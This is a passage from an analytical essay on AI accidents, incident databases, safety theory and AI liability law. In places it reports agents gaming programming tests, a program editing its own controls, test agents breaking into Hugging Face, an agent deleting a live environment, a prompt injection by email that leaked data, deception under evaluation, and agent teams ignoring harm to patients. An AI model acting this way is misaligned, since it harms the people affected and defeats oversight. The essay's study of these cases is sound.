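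The two theories conflict less when we consider how organisations change over time. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile them. In their account, a reliable organisation slowly drifts as its staff find quicker ways to do routine work. These shortcuts loosen the coupling between teams and usually do no harm. But when an emergency forces the teams to coordinate closely again, they no longer know how. High reliability theory describes how organisations resist this drift, and Perrow's theory describes what may happen if they don't. Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that an inevitable accident hardly matters if the system would go out of use before it happened.

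The reliable organisations matter to the argument about AI because they suggest that safety can be managed even when components are imperfect. Kroll and colleagues give the example of large internet companies, which keep their services running through "site reliability engineering", in which managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If failures use up that allowance, engineers can delay new features, and a manager who overrides them faces consequences.

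This is good evidence that software companies can adopt the habits of safer industries. But outages are unusual failures, because customers notice them within minutes, the company loses money, and restarting the service usually ends them. Nobody noticed so quickly when health-care software underestimated the needs of Black patients. Kroll and colleagues say that the method works where leaders already have a long-term interest in reliability, and that elsewhere regulators may have to apply pressure.

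### What the theories say about AI companies

Kroll and colleagues find in AI development the same habits that preceded past disasters, including constant rush, hostility to bad news and the assumption that safe components make a safe system. They are also sceptical about relying on a "human in the loop". After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver even though the software had failed. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

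Their remedies would mostly change who has authority, by giving critics access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. In experiments, teams gained little from merely assigning someone to play devil's advocate. The *Challenger* engineers were allowed to object, but their objections did not stop the launch.

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's work to the leading AI laboratories and find all four conditions they look for: pressure to release products, false confidence from earlier releases, internal divisions that keep warnings from reaching decision-makers, and weak outside oversight. Their closest comparison is with Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. During development, Boeing gave a flight-control program that began as a minor feature more control over the plane, yet the program relied on a single sensor. Boeing employees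 also did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf. Similarly, AI companies write the safety policies that limit them, run the tests and decide whether they have complied.

The comparison is reasonable, but it does not show that AI companies are drifting towards a disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because they were well documented, and say that the cases show how drift works, not how often it leads to disaster. They also concede that staff resignations and revised safety policies could mean a company is learning. And AI developers discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

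### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy while people keep control of it. To prevent accidents, they recommend tools from older fields, such as circuit breakers, which stop a system when it passes a set threshold, and the "least privilege" rule, which gives each program only the access it needs. They also describe competition that erodes safety as an old problem, seen in steamboats, mining and meatpacking, that regulators can end by making companies bear the costs of their accidents. The essay leaves out military AI, so its argument does not extend to the strike in Minab.

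Narayanan and Kapoor treat misalignment, in which a system acts against its developer's or user's intent, as separate from accidents. They reason that a misaligned system does what someone designed or told it to do, but the design or command did not express what that person wanted. By Leveson's definition, this is an ordinary accident when an unwanted loss results, even if the parts meet their specifications. So two leading versions of the "ordinary accident" view disagree about what an accident is. If specification gaming counts as an accident, a science of accidents has to account for Eurisko's H59 and the agents that cheat on programming tests.

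Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone would ever give much power to a system that takes instructions dangerously literally. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Most organisations would like to work this way, but Barkett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's agents were still being evaluated when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents harmed another company during testing that should have been finished before they could harm anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had not isolated the agents well enough, which is an ordinary security failure.

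The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It forecasts very rapid progress and agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but denies that they would hold against much more capable systems. It argues that good passwords protect a company from ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency facing a rival such as Mossad also has to ask whether its own staff are loyal. For AI, the counterpart of loyalty is alignment. The analogy is persuasive only if such systems are coming. Research on past accidents cannot settle that difference in forecasts, which *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), written by members of both teams, sets out at the start.

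*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson also accepts the argument about gradual economic effects, but thinks AI's risks are abnormal because new abilities can emerge that even the developers did not expect.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over restrictions on who may have powerful AI. They note that programs have long been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and that defenders benefited because they could search their own systems first. This is a good answer about deliberate attacks, where both sides can use the same tool, but it is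 less helpful for accidents, which have no attacker and where defenders may not know what to search for.

### Whether the theory fits too much

The first premise is hard to refute because almost every accident has an organisational condition in its history. NORAD had no proper check on its outgoing messages, Knight Capital's staff overlooked 97 emails, and Israeli police did not ask an Arabic speaker. In Mackie's terms, each was an inus condition of what followed. But the theory fits the failed chip at NORAD as well as it fits the mistranslation in the Israeli case, so we cannot use its fit to decide whether the two accidents need the same kind of repair.

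An investigator who has established that managers were in a hurry and ignored warnings must still find out how the failure happened. At the Texas hospital, somebody had to work out which keystrokes produced the overdose. Similarly, every ordinary fire needs oxygen, so fire services keep blankets and foam. They must still find out what is burning, because water, which puts out a wood fire, spreads an oil fire.

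Narayanan and Kapoor nearly admit this. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say their thesis strikes many readers as "almost tautological" and call it "a very weak claim". A weak claim is easy to defend, but it gives little support to the strong conclusion that research on AI's own hazards is misdirected. Kroll and colleagues have a related difficulty because they define an "AI system" to include procurement, incentives and even political and economic forces. Under that definition no model can fail outside an organisation, so the second premise is true by definition.

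Defenders have two good answers. One is that a general theory can still point to remedies that specialists neglect. Programmers who thought of the Therac-25 as a software problem could have corrected one error after another, whereas hardware interlocks would have stopped the beam even after errors that nobody had found. The other is that parts of the theory can be tested. Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of AI companies' safety policies. A company that is learning would change its policies in response to new safety findings, while one that is drifting would loosen them in response to competitors' releases. Nobody has yet published such a comparison, which would also need to include companies that drifted without having an accident.

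### Hazards in a component without a full specification

The third premise depends on whether hazard analysis works when nobody can write down everything a component will do. Kroll and colleagues leave this open. They ask whether STAMP needs changes for systems that people specify "inductively rather than procedurally", meaning by examples instead of instructions.

The dairy with the bottle camera suggests that an analyst can use the method without knowing what the model learned. The loss is an injured customer, and the hazard is a cracked bottle leaving the plant. The camera controls the line by rejecting bottles, so the dangerous action is failing to reject a cracked one. Since the packers left, nobody has told the managers about cracks the camera missed. The analyst can see all this and recommend a final scan or a regular sample of passed bottles. She would not have predicted the trouble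 with the new lamps, but she could recommend these checks without predicting it.

This works because the camera can do only two things, pass a bottle or reject it. A coding agent with access to a command line can do thousands, and some of them change the system that the diagram describes. H59 edited the records that were supposed to control it. One of the agents that Luo and colleagues audited found a way around their block. In such cases, a diagram that was correct when the analyst drew it may be wrong hours later. She can make it reliable again by restricting the agent's access until few actions remain, which is the rule of least privilege, but this also makes the agent less useful.

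People therefore need to be able to list the component's possible actions and connections, but they don't need a full specification of its behaviour. Defenders of the ordinary view can add that engineers have never had a specification for human workers either, and have designed around them for a century. For example, factory designers learned to build machines that would not start until the guard was in place, whoever was operating them.

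That is a strong reply, but engineers had a century to learn how tired or hurried people tend to err. A developer may replace an AI model within months with one that behaves differently, as the swings in cheating across three of Anthropic's models showed. Safety engineers can apply the same kind of analysis to each model, but they can't assume that what they learned about one model's errors will hold for the next.

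### Failures that nobody can learn from

Aviation became safe largely because investigators examined wreckage and regulators acted on what they found. Barkett and colleagues argue that this might not be possible with AI. Investigators could establish what had happened at Three Mile Island and to *Challenger*, and institutions survived to make reforms. People might neither recover from a sufficiently large AI failure nor understand it well enough to learn from it.

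An unrecoverable failure is possible without AI, since a false nuclear alarm could have led to one. The claim about clarity is more specific to AI, because an engineer can measure the erosion of a rubber seal far more easily than what a neural network has learned. Records of an agent's actions may still explain an accident, however.

Defenders reply that safety science can be applied before disasters happen. Analysts use STAMP to look for hazards in advance. In a "premortem", a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the likely reasons, which lets people voice doubts they might have kept to themselves. High reliability theory is especially relevant because it describes organisations that must limit trial and error and so learn from simulations and near misses.

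Developers can learn from a rehearsal only if it resembles real use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats deception, where a system behaves well under evaluation and harmfully once it has power, as an engineering problem. It says developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deception. Writers at the AI Futures Project doubt that such controls would hold against a system much more capable than its supervisors. If they are right, a long record of successful tests would be as misleading as the shuttle's 24 safe flights, and for a worse reason, since the system, unlike the shuttle's seals, would be trying to pass.

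The sides also disagree about how much weight to give such a possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. They give nuclear war as an example of a risk that is not speculative, but the AI Futures Project replies that this risk is hardly better measured. The middle half of forecasts on one prediction site put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 between 16% and 40%. The AI Futures Project also recalls people who, in early 2020, thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to prepare for.

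The two views differ less in practice than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor support early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers, because these would help on either view. Barkett and colleagues want stricter rules because a failure might be irrecoverable. A company could move to the next stage of a release only after producing positive evidence of safety, and people who do not report to the managers pushing for release would have the power to stop it. This reverses the burden of proof that the *Challenger* engineers faced. The remedy is traditional, though evaluators would need new methods to produce the evidence.

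### Williams and Yampolskiy's two sets of scales

Williams and Yampolskiy accept most of the argument that AI accidents are ordinary technological accidents, then add to it. For any AI system, they first ask questions that would suit a chemical plant: how soon an error takes effect, whether operators can see it, whether anyone is watching, and whether they can correct it. They rate coupling and complexity to estimate the risk of a system accident. Then they rate the AI itself from 0 to 3 on its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape confinement, and how easily people mistake it for a human. They say that some deployed systems create "unique dangers that traditional risk analysis does not cover".

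The advice also depends on the second set of ratings. If an AI reaches level 2 on any of these scales, its operators should take the precautions they would take against a weak human adversary. If it may reach level 3, they should also cut it off from outside networks. In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy reserved level 3 for AI that did not yet exist. On the escape scale, level 3 means that an AI has the ability and drive to break through most security measures, which seems less remote since the Hugging Face break-in.

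Neither set of scales is very precise. Williams and Yampolskiy rated a robot vacuum cleaner 0 on every AI scale and put the worst damage it could do at a few hundred dollars. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free. Facebook's translator would probably have received low ratings too, because a bad translation of a greeting normally harms nobody and its developers are unlikely to have listed the Israeli police among the things it controlled. Still, rating both the AI and the system around it avoids a mistake that both sides tend to make, since a simple program can be dangerous in a tightly coupled plant and an inventive agent can be dangerous even in a simple one.

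### Who is responsible in a team of AI agents

An experiment from November 2026 comes close to directly testing the ordinary view. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same work to single AI agents and to teams of nine built on the same model, in which a manager agent divided the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set the goals of catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

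No agent could meet both the safety requirement and the cost limit. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to be safe. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Even a program that treated exactly 27 sepsis patients and no one else would have cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445 per patient, which was over the limit. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured how many sepsis cases their programs caught.

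Teams generally made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it in bystanders at emergencies since the 1960s.

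The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better, though results varied across models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements.

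A statistical analysis supports this explanation. Averaged across the models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference shrank to about 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from transcripts, knowing each run's final result. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

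On balance, the result supports the ordinary-accident view of where the failure lay. Each agent was acceptably safe alone, so testing them individually did not reveal how the team would behave, as one would expect from Leveson's work. The repair required no retraining. The safety lead's authority also fits Kroll and colleagues' claim that critics achieve little unless they can affect decisions.

The study gives less support to the premise that established methods work whatever a system's parts are. Independent review is a standard safeguard in human organisations, and here it mostly failed. The study included no human teams, so nobody knows whether people would have done better on the same task. The cause may also differ between people and agents. A bystander may assume that someone else has already called for help, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that agents kept to their assigned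 tasks partly because developers train them to follow instructions closely. A manager who knew only the human research might have guessed the remedy, but not how much each team needed it. Mythos Preview had the widest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the narrowest on the news task, so a company would have to test its own team of agents on its own work.

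## How incident databases and investigators record causes

Good accident records should show whether most accidents involving AI have ordinary causes. Aviation has such records. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that specialist teams investigate accidents at length for the US National Transportation Safety Board's public database, whereas the AI databases modelled on it are community efforts. These rely mainly on news reports, so the recorded cause is often the judgement of someone who has seen neither the system nor its logs.

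### How an event gets into the AI Incident Database

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) introduced the AI Incident Database, which then held just over 1,000 reports. A report is a source, usually a news article, that describes an incident, and one incident may have dozens of reports. Computer scientists and philosophers have long argued over how to define AI, so the database uses a growing set of rules instead of a fixed definition.

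*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules for including an incident. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one adequate source. The AI must also have helped to cause the harm, though it need not be the main cause. Editors leave the event out if they judge that the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They do not decide whether every allegation is true.

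The guide words this causal test in two ways, which can give different results. One is whether the event would have happened without the AI system, and the other is whether it would have happened without the system's action or omission. In the invented dairy, the accident fails the first version because, even without the camera, the packers would be gone and the cracked bottle would still reach the customer. It passes the second because the injury would not have happened without the camera's mistake.

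The rules also exclude routine outages and errors that occur only in testing. If Amazon is right that no customer contacted it about the Cost Explorer outage, the outage would probably not qualify, even if Kiro was entirely to blame. An agent that cheats on a programming benchmark would not qualify either. These limits are sensible for a record of harm, but they exclude much of the best evidence for failures specific to AI.

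The 1983 alarm might not qualify today either. For a near miss, something independent of the system must have prevented the harm, and a built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not count. Petrov could count as such a safeguard, because his job was to validate warnings and the guide's definition of an AI system can include its human operators.

### Who assigns the cause

Editors of the AI Incident Database name the alleged developer, the deployer and whoever was harmed, but outside groups classify the causes. McGregor designed the database so that these groups would not have to agree with one another, and its *List of taxonomies* leaves each scheme under its contributors' control.

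Human annotators apply the scheme from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Two of them code each incident independently and others review the result, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. The process is slow, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports 214 incidents with CSET codes.

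*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses Claude Sonnet, a language model, to label the causes of incidents with the scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. The model receives all the reports on an incident, summarises them and assigns the causal labels. A second request rates the severity of the harm. Mylius calls the resulting trends "illustrative". His spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

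The scheme allows one main cause per incident. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines the choices:

- **AI:** the risk comes from the system's own decisions or actions.
- **Human:** it comes from what people did, such as choosing poor training data or using the system improperly.
- **Other:** the main cause is neither, or is unclear.

The model labeled the 1983 alarm "AI" and "unintentional", and filed it under lack of capability or robustness. The AI Incident Database lists 27 reports on the event. The first is a Wikipedia article, most of the rest are obituaries of Petrov or tributes to him, and none is a technical account by Podvig or Forden. The CSET annotator who decided that the system was not AI therefore concluded that there was "no AI harm". If the system was not AI, "other" was the correct choice in the MIT scheme. Human coders also make mistakes. An earlier CSET coding of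 the same entry marks the system as not in public-sector use, although it belonged to the Soviet military.

The 2010 crash is classified under malicious actors and misuse, with the labels "AI" and "intentional". The AI Incident Database lists 30 reports on the crash. Sixteen date from 2015, the year of Sarao's arrest, and one has the headline "Guy Trading at Home Caused the Flash Crash". Only one of the 30 gives the regulators' findings. This mix of reports probably explains why the classification emphasizes malice.

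No known cause of the crash fits this combination of labels. Sarao acted intentionally, but he was a person, and the scheme classes improper use as human. The fund company's selling program could count as AI in the broad sense, but nobody intended it to help crash the market. The labels seem to combine the program from one explanation with Sarao's intent from the other. A coder using a third scheme suggested that the technology might be regression, a way of predicting numbers from data, but added that this was valid only if the software had suggested prices automatically. The entry also dates the crash to 8 May, two days late.

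### A police officer and a licence-plate reader

A recent entry in the AI Incident Database, Incident 1697 (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*), has a weaker link to AI. A former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, pleaded guilty after using police databases to track his mistress, her partners and his wife. The city has 46 cameras that photograph passing vehicles, read their plates and compare them with police records, according to Voice of OC's *Will Costa Mesa Ditch License Plate Surveillance Cameras After Cop Stalking Scandal* (2026). Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the officer also searched the state's police records system and kept using the plate readers after his department put him on leave.

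The cameras count as AI under the database's rules because reading a plate from a photograph is a form of machine perception. The rules also cover deliberate misuse of a tool that works as designed. The entry probably passes the causal test too, because an ordinary records search gives an owner's address but not where the car has been. But nobody has reported that the software misread anything, and closing the officer's account on the day he went on leave would have stopped part of the tracking, whatever technology he used. Someone studying surveillance could reasonably count the case as an AI incident, but it is not evidence that AI is unreliable.

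### Current totals and the OECD's monitor

The MIT labels cover 988 incidents:

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 699 | 71% |
| Human | 281 | 28% |
| Other | 8 | 1% |

The database's incident numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026. The actual count is lower because editors merge duplicates and retire their numbers, but hundreds of entries probably have no MIT label. The 1983 and 2010 entries are unusually hard to classify, so their doubtful labels can't be used to estimate an error rate for the rest. They show that "AI" in the table can refer to a system that a human coder thought was not AI.

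The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and more automated collection. It defines an incident as any event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. It also collects hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The AI Incident Database generally files these separately as "issues".

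According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events. Language models then sort the roughly 1,000 events that mention AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD does not verify the articles. The methodology gives the daily yield as about 10 in one place and 30 in another, and it includes no running total and no split between AI and human causes. Even at 10 a day, the monitor would pass 1,697 in less than six months.

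The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Another step is meant to merge similar events, but a long investigation could still appear as several incidents. For example, newspapers published important findings about the Minab strike in March, July, September and October.

### Whether coders agree

The best test of the labels so far covered only 10 incidents. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified the incidents, using only the reports in the database. The researchers measured agreement on ordered scales with a weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act.

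The experts then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight language models' labels with the agreed ones. On the causal labels, every model matched the agreed labels more often than the experts had matched each other. A model could do this and still be less accurate than either expert. Suppose each expert picks the agreed label 80% of the time, and they err independently. They will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they can match each other in at most 68% of cases. A model that picks the agreed label 70% of the time would exceed that figure.

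The causal score also combines three questions, including an easy one about whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The answer is "after" for 958 of the 988 incidents in the database, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that coders can reliably tell AI causes from human ones. Perfect agreement about the 2010 crash might only mean that the coders had all read about Sarao, since they worked from the same reports.

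### Whether failures are growing in number and severity

Yampolskiy predicted from his list that AI failures would become more frequent and more serious. Arnold and Toner (2021) make a similar forecast in *AI Accidents*, but for different reasons. They argue that modern machine learning is fragile and that organisations are building it into power plants, hospitals and weapons, so the potential harm from accidents will grow. In one of their invented scenarios, a missile-defence system mistakes glare on the horizon for launches, much as Oko did, but fires interceptors without waiting for someone like Petrov to judge whether the alarm is real.

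Their argument does not depend on a count of past failures, which is an advantage, because such counts mix several things together. The number of reported incidents is the number of uses, times the rate of harm per use, times the share of harmful events that somebody reports. In this invented case, reports triple while the technology gets safer:

| | Year 1 | Year 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 400 million | × 4 |
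| Harmful events per million uses | 4 | 2 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful events | 400 | 800 | × 2 |
| Share reported | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 120 | × 3 |

Harmful events doubled, so Yampolskiy would still be right that failures had become more frequent. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the rate of harmful events per use, which halved. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates unless they know how much people use each system.

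The definition of AI can also create a trend. Suppose journalists gradually start to describe more and more ordinary software as AI:

| Year | All entries | Ordinary software faults | Remaining entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 2024 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 2026 | 110 | 80 | 30 |

The full list of faults more than doubles in four years, but the number that need a property specific to AI to explain them stays the same.

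The dates on entries can mislead too. In September 2026 the database's editors added Incident 1690, about a police lieutenant in Kansas who tracked his estranged wife with a license plate reader. Police had arrested him in 2022, but a chart by date of entry would count his case as part of a rise in 2026.

Much of the change in the real data comes from deliberate misuse, which Yampolskiy excluded. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the shares of incidents with intentional causes and with human causes have risen every year since 2021, while the share due to lack of capability or robustness has fallen. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. The number of capability failures could still be rising even as their share falls, because the total number of incidents is growing.

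Severity is even harder to test because the two experts agreed so little about it. A longer list also tends to contain a more severe worst case, even if the typical failure stays the same. If one harmful event in 500 is fatal, the chance of at least one fatal event is 33% among 200 events and 70% among 600.

Yampolskiy is probably right that AI failures are becoming more numerous, mainly because so many more people and organisations use AI. His list of failures is weak evidence for this, since most of its entries were recent when he compiled it, and recent events are the easiest to find. Nobody has yet shown that the typical failure is becoming more serious.

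### Recording several causes together

People who investigate accidents rarely have to pick one main cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other hazardous industries to AI agents, and record three kinds of cause for each incident. System factors are choices in the agent's development, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent had at the time. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. They use the term to describe behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

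Amazon's outage of December 2025 shows the advantage. Amazon blamed the user instead of the AI, but an investigator using this framework could record both:

| Kind of cause | In the December outage | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Anything in Kiro's training or design that made deletion a likely choice | Design documents and records of changes |
| Contextual factors | The engineer's broad permissions, and the task Kiro received | Prompts, permission settings and records from the tools |
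| The agent's own errors | The choice to delete a live environment, if the press reports are right | Logs of Kiro's reasoning and actions |

Amazon developed and used Kiro, so it presumably holds all of this evidence. In other cases, the developer has the design documents, the company running the agent has some of the logs, and perhaps only the user knows which permissions she granted. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases contain almost none of this evidence, and that developers have little incentive to share what they find.

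In Ezell and colleagues' test case, researchers had discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data. Public information was enough to identify a likely cause of each kind, such as filters that failed to catch the instructions. But it did not show whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway, two faults that a developer might repair quite differently.

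The evidence may also disappear. In 2025 Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and it kept nothing for some customers, under agreements with them. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing this data for longer where accidents are more likely or could be more serious. Even complete logs may not show why a model acted, because the reasoning it writes down is not always the reasoning that produced the action.

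The framework does not cover institutional causes well. The aviation scheme it draws on has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influence. Ezell and colleagues mention organisational practices, but Amazon's lack of a second reviewer and its usage target for Kiro do not fit naturally into any of their three kinds of cause. An investigator who used only the framework might explain Kiro's choice in detail and miss the managers' decisions.

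### What breaks inside an AI service

Companies that run AI services keep internal records of incidents. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) used such records in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* to classify all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers.

| Category | Incidents | Share | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
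| Inference engine | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted memory or processors, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Faulty machines, badly configured deployments |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong request headers |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Faulty alerts, problems during updates |

Only 24% of the incidents are labelled as infrastructure or operations failures. But most failures in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it, were also of a kind that any busy online service might have. Engineers dealt with them by ordinary means, such as adding capacity, restarting machines and correcting code. In nearly half of the incidents, they only had to monitor the problem.

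When the researchers labelled 31 of the incidents a second time, the kappa was 0.89, far above the MIT experts' 0.31 for severity. The engineers had internal logs and a written rulebook. If an incident had several causes, they recorded whichever appeared first in the incident summary. That rule makes coders consistent, but it also makes each cause's share of incidents depend partly on the order in which the summaries list causes.

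This study is good evidence about outages, but it does not establish the ordinary view that AI mostly fails as other software does. None of its four categories has an obvious place for a model that gives a customer fluent but dangerous advice without timing out or crashing. The closest is a small group of invalid outputs, which the engineers traced to faulty configuration. The AI Incident Database has the opposite bias, because its editors would accept the dangerous advice if it harmed someone but reject nearly all of the 156 outages. Combining the two collections would not give the true share of ordinary causes either, because nobody knows what fraction of each kind of failure they include.

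## What the attribution changes in law and responsibility

Mislabeling an accident in an incident database distorts a statistic, but in law, classifying an accident as an AI failure can determine whether a company has to report it. The classification less often affects who pays for the harm, because most of the law that courts apply after an accident is not specific to AI.

### Laws that apply only to AI

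The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote, so the definition is close to the narrow sense of AI. The Act would not cover the program that sold 9% of trading volume in 2010, but it would probably cover one that had learned its own percentage from market data. It would not cover Oko or Maven however they worked, because it exempts military systems.

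The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. The same duty applies to providers of general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

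The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The high-risk rules were due to apply on the same day, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

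In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI filed a serious incident report under the EU AI Act. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training company's blog, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required one. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a more authoritative legal analysis, Herbosch (2026) considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The Act's wording leaves room for doubt because nobody died, no power station stopped, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. The Act would not have applied at all if an OpenAI employee had broken in by hand.

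The duties in AI rules are often less specific to AI than the rules' scope. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks providers to decide who oversees each systemic risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who checks the others' work, and to promote a healthy risk culture. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that these measures reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries.

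California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, which the break-in did not. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. Neither law would have covered Facebook's translator or the health-care software that underestimated Black patients' needs, although both systems had learned from data.

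### Laws that apply to everything

The EU's revised product liability directive takes the opposite approach. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats all software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless.

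The customer who cut her lip on the dairy's cracked bottle would have a simple claim under these rules, because the bottle was defective and it cut her. She could win without knowing that the dairy used a camera, and the engineer, the manager and the regulator could keep arguing about causes without delaying her compensation.

Learning still matters in two parts of the directive. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. Courts must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether a product is defective. The directive therefore treats learning as a fact about a particular product, so nobody has to decide first whether the product is "AI".

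Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it. Individuals can claim only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data.

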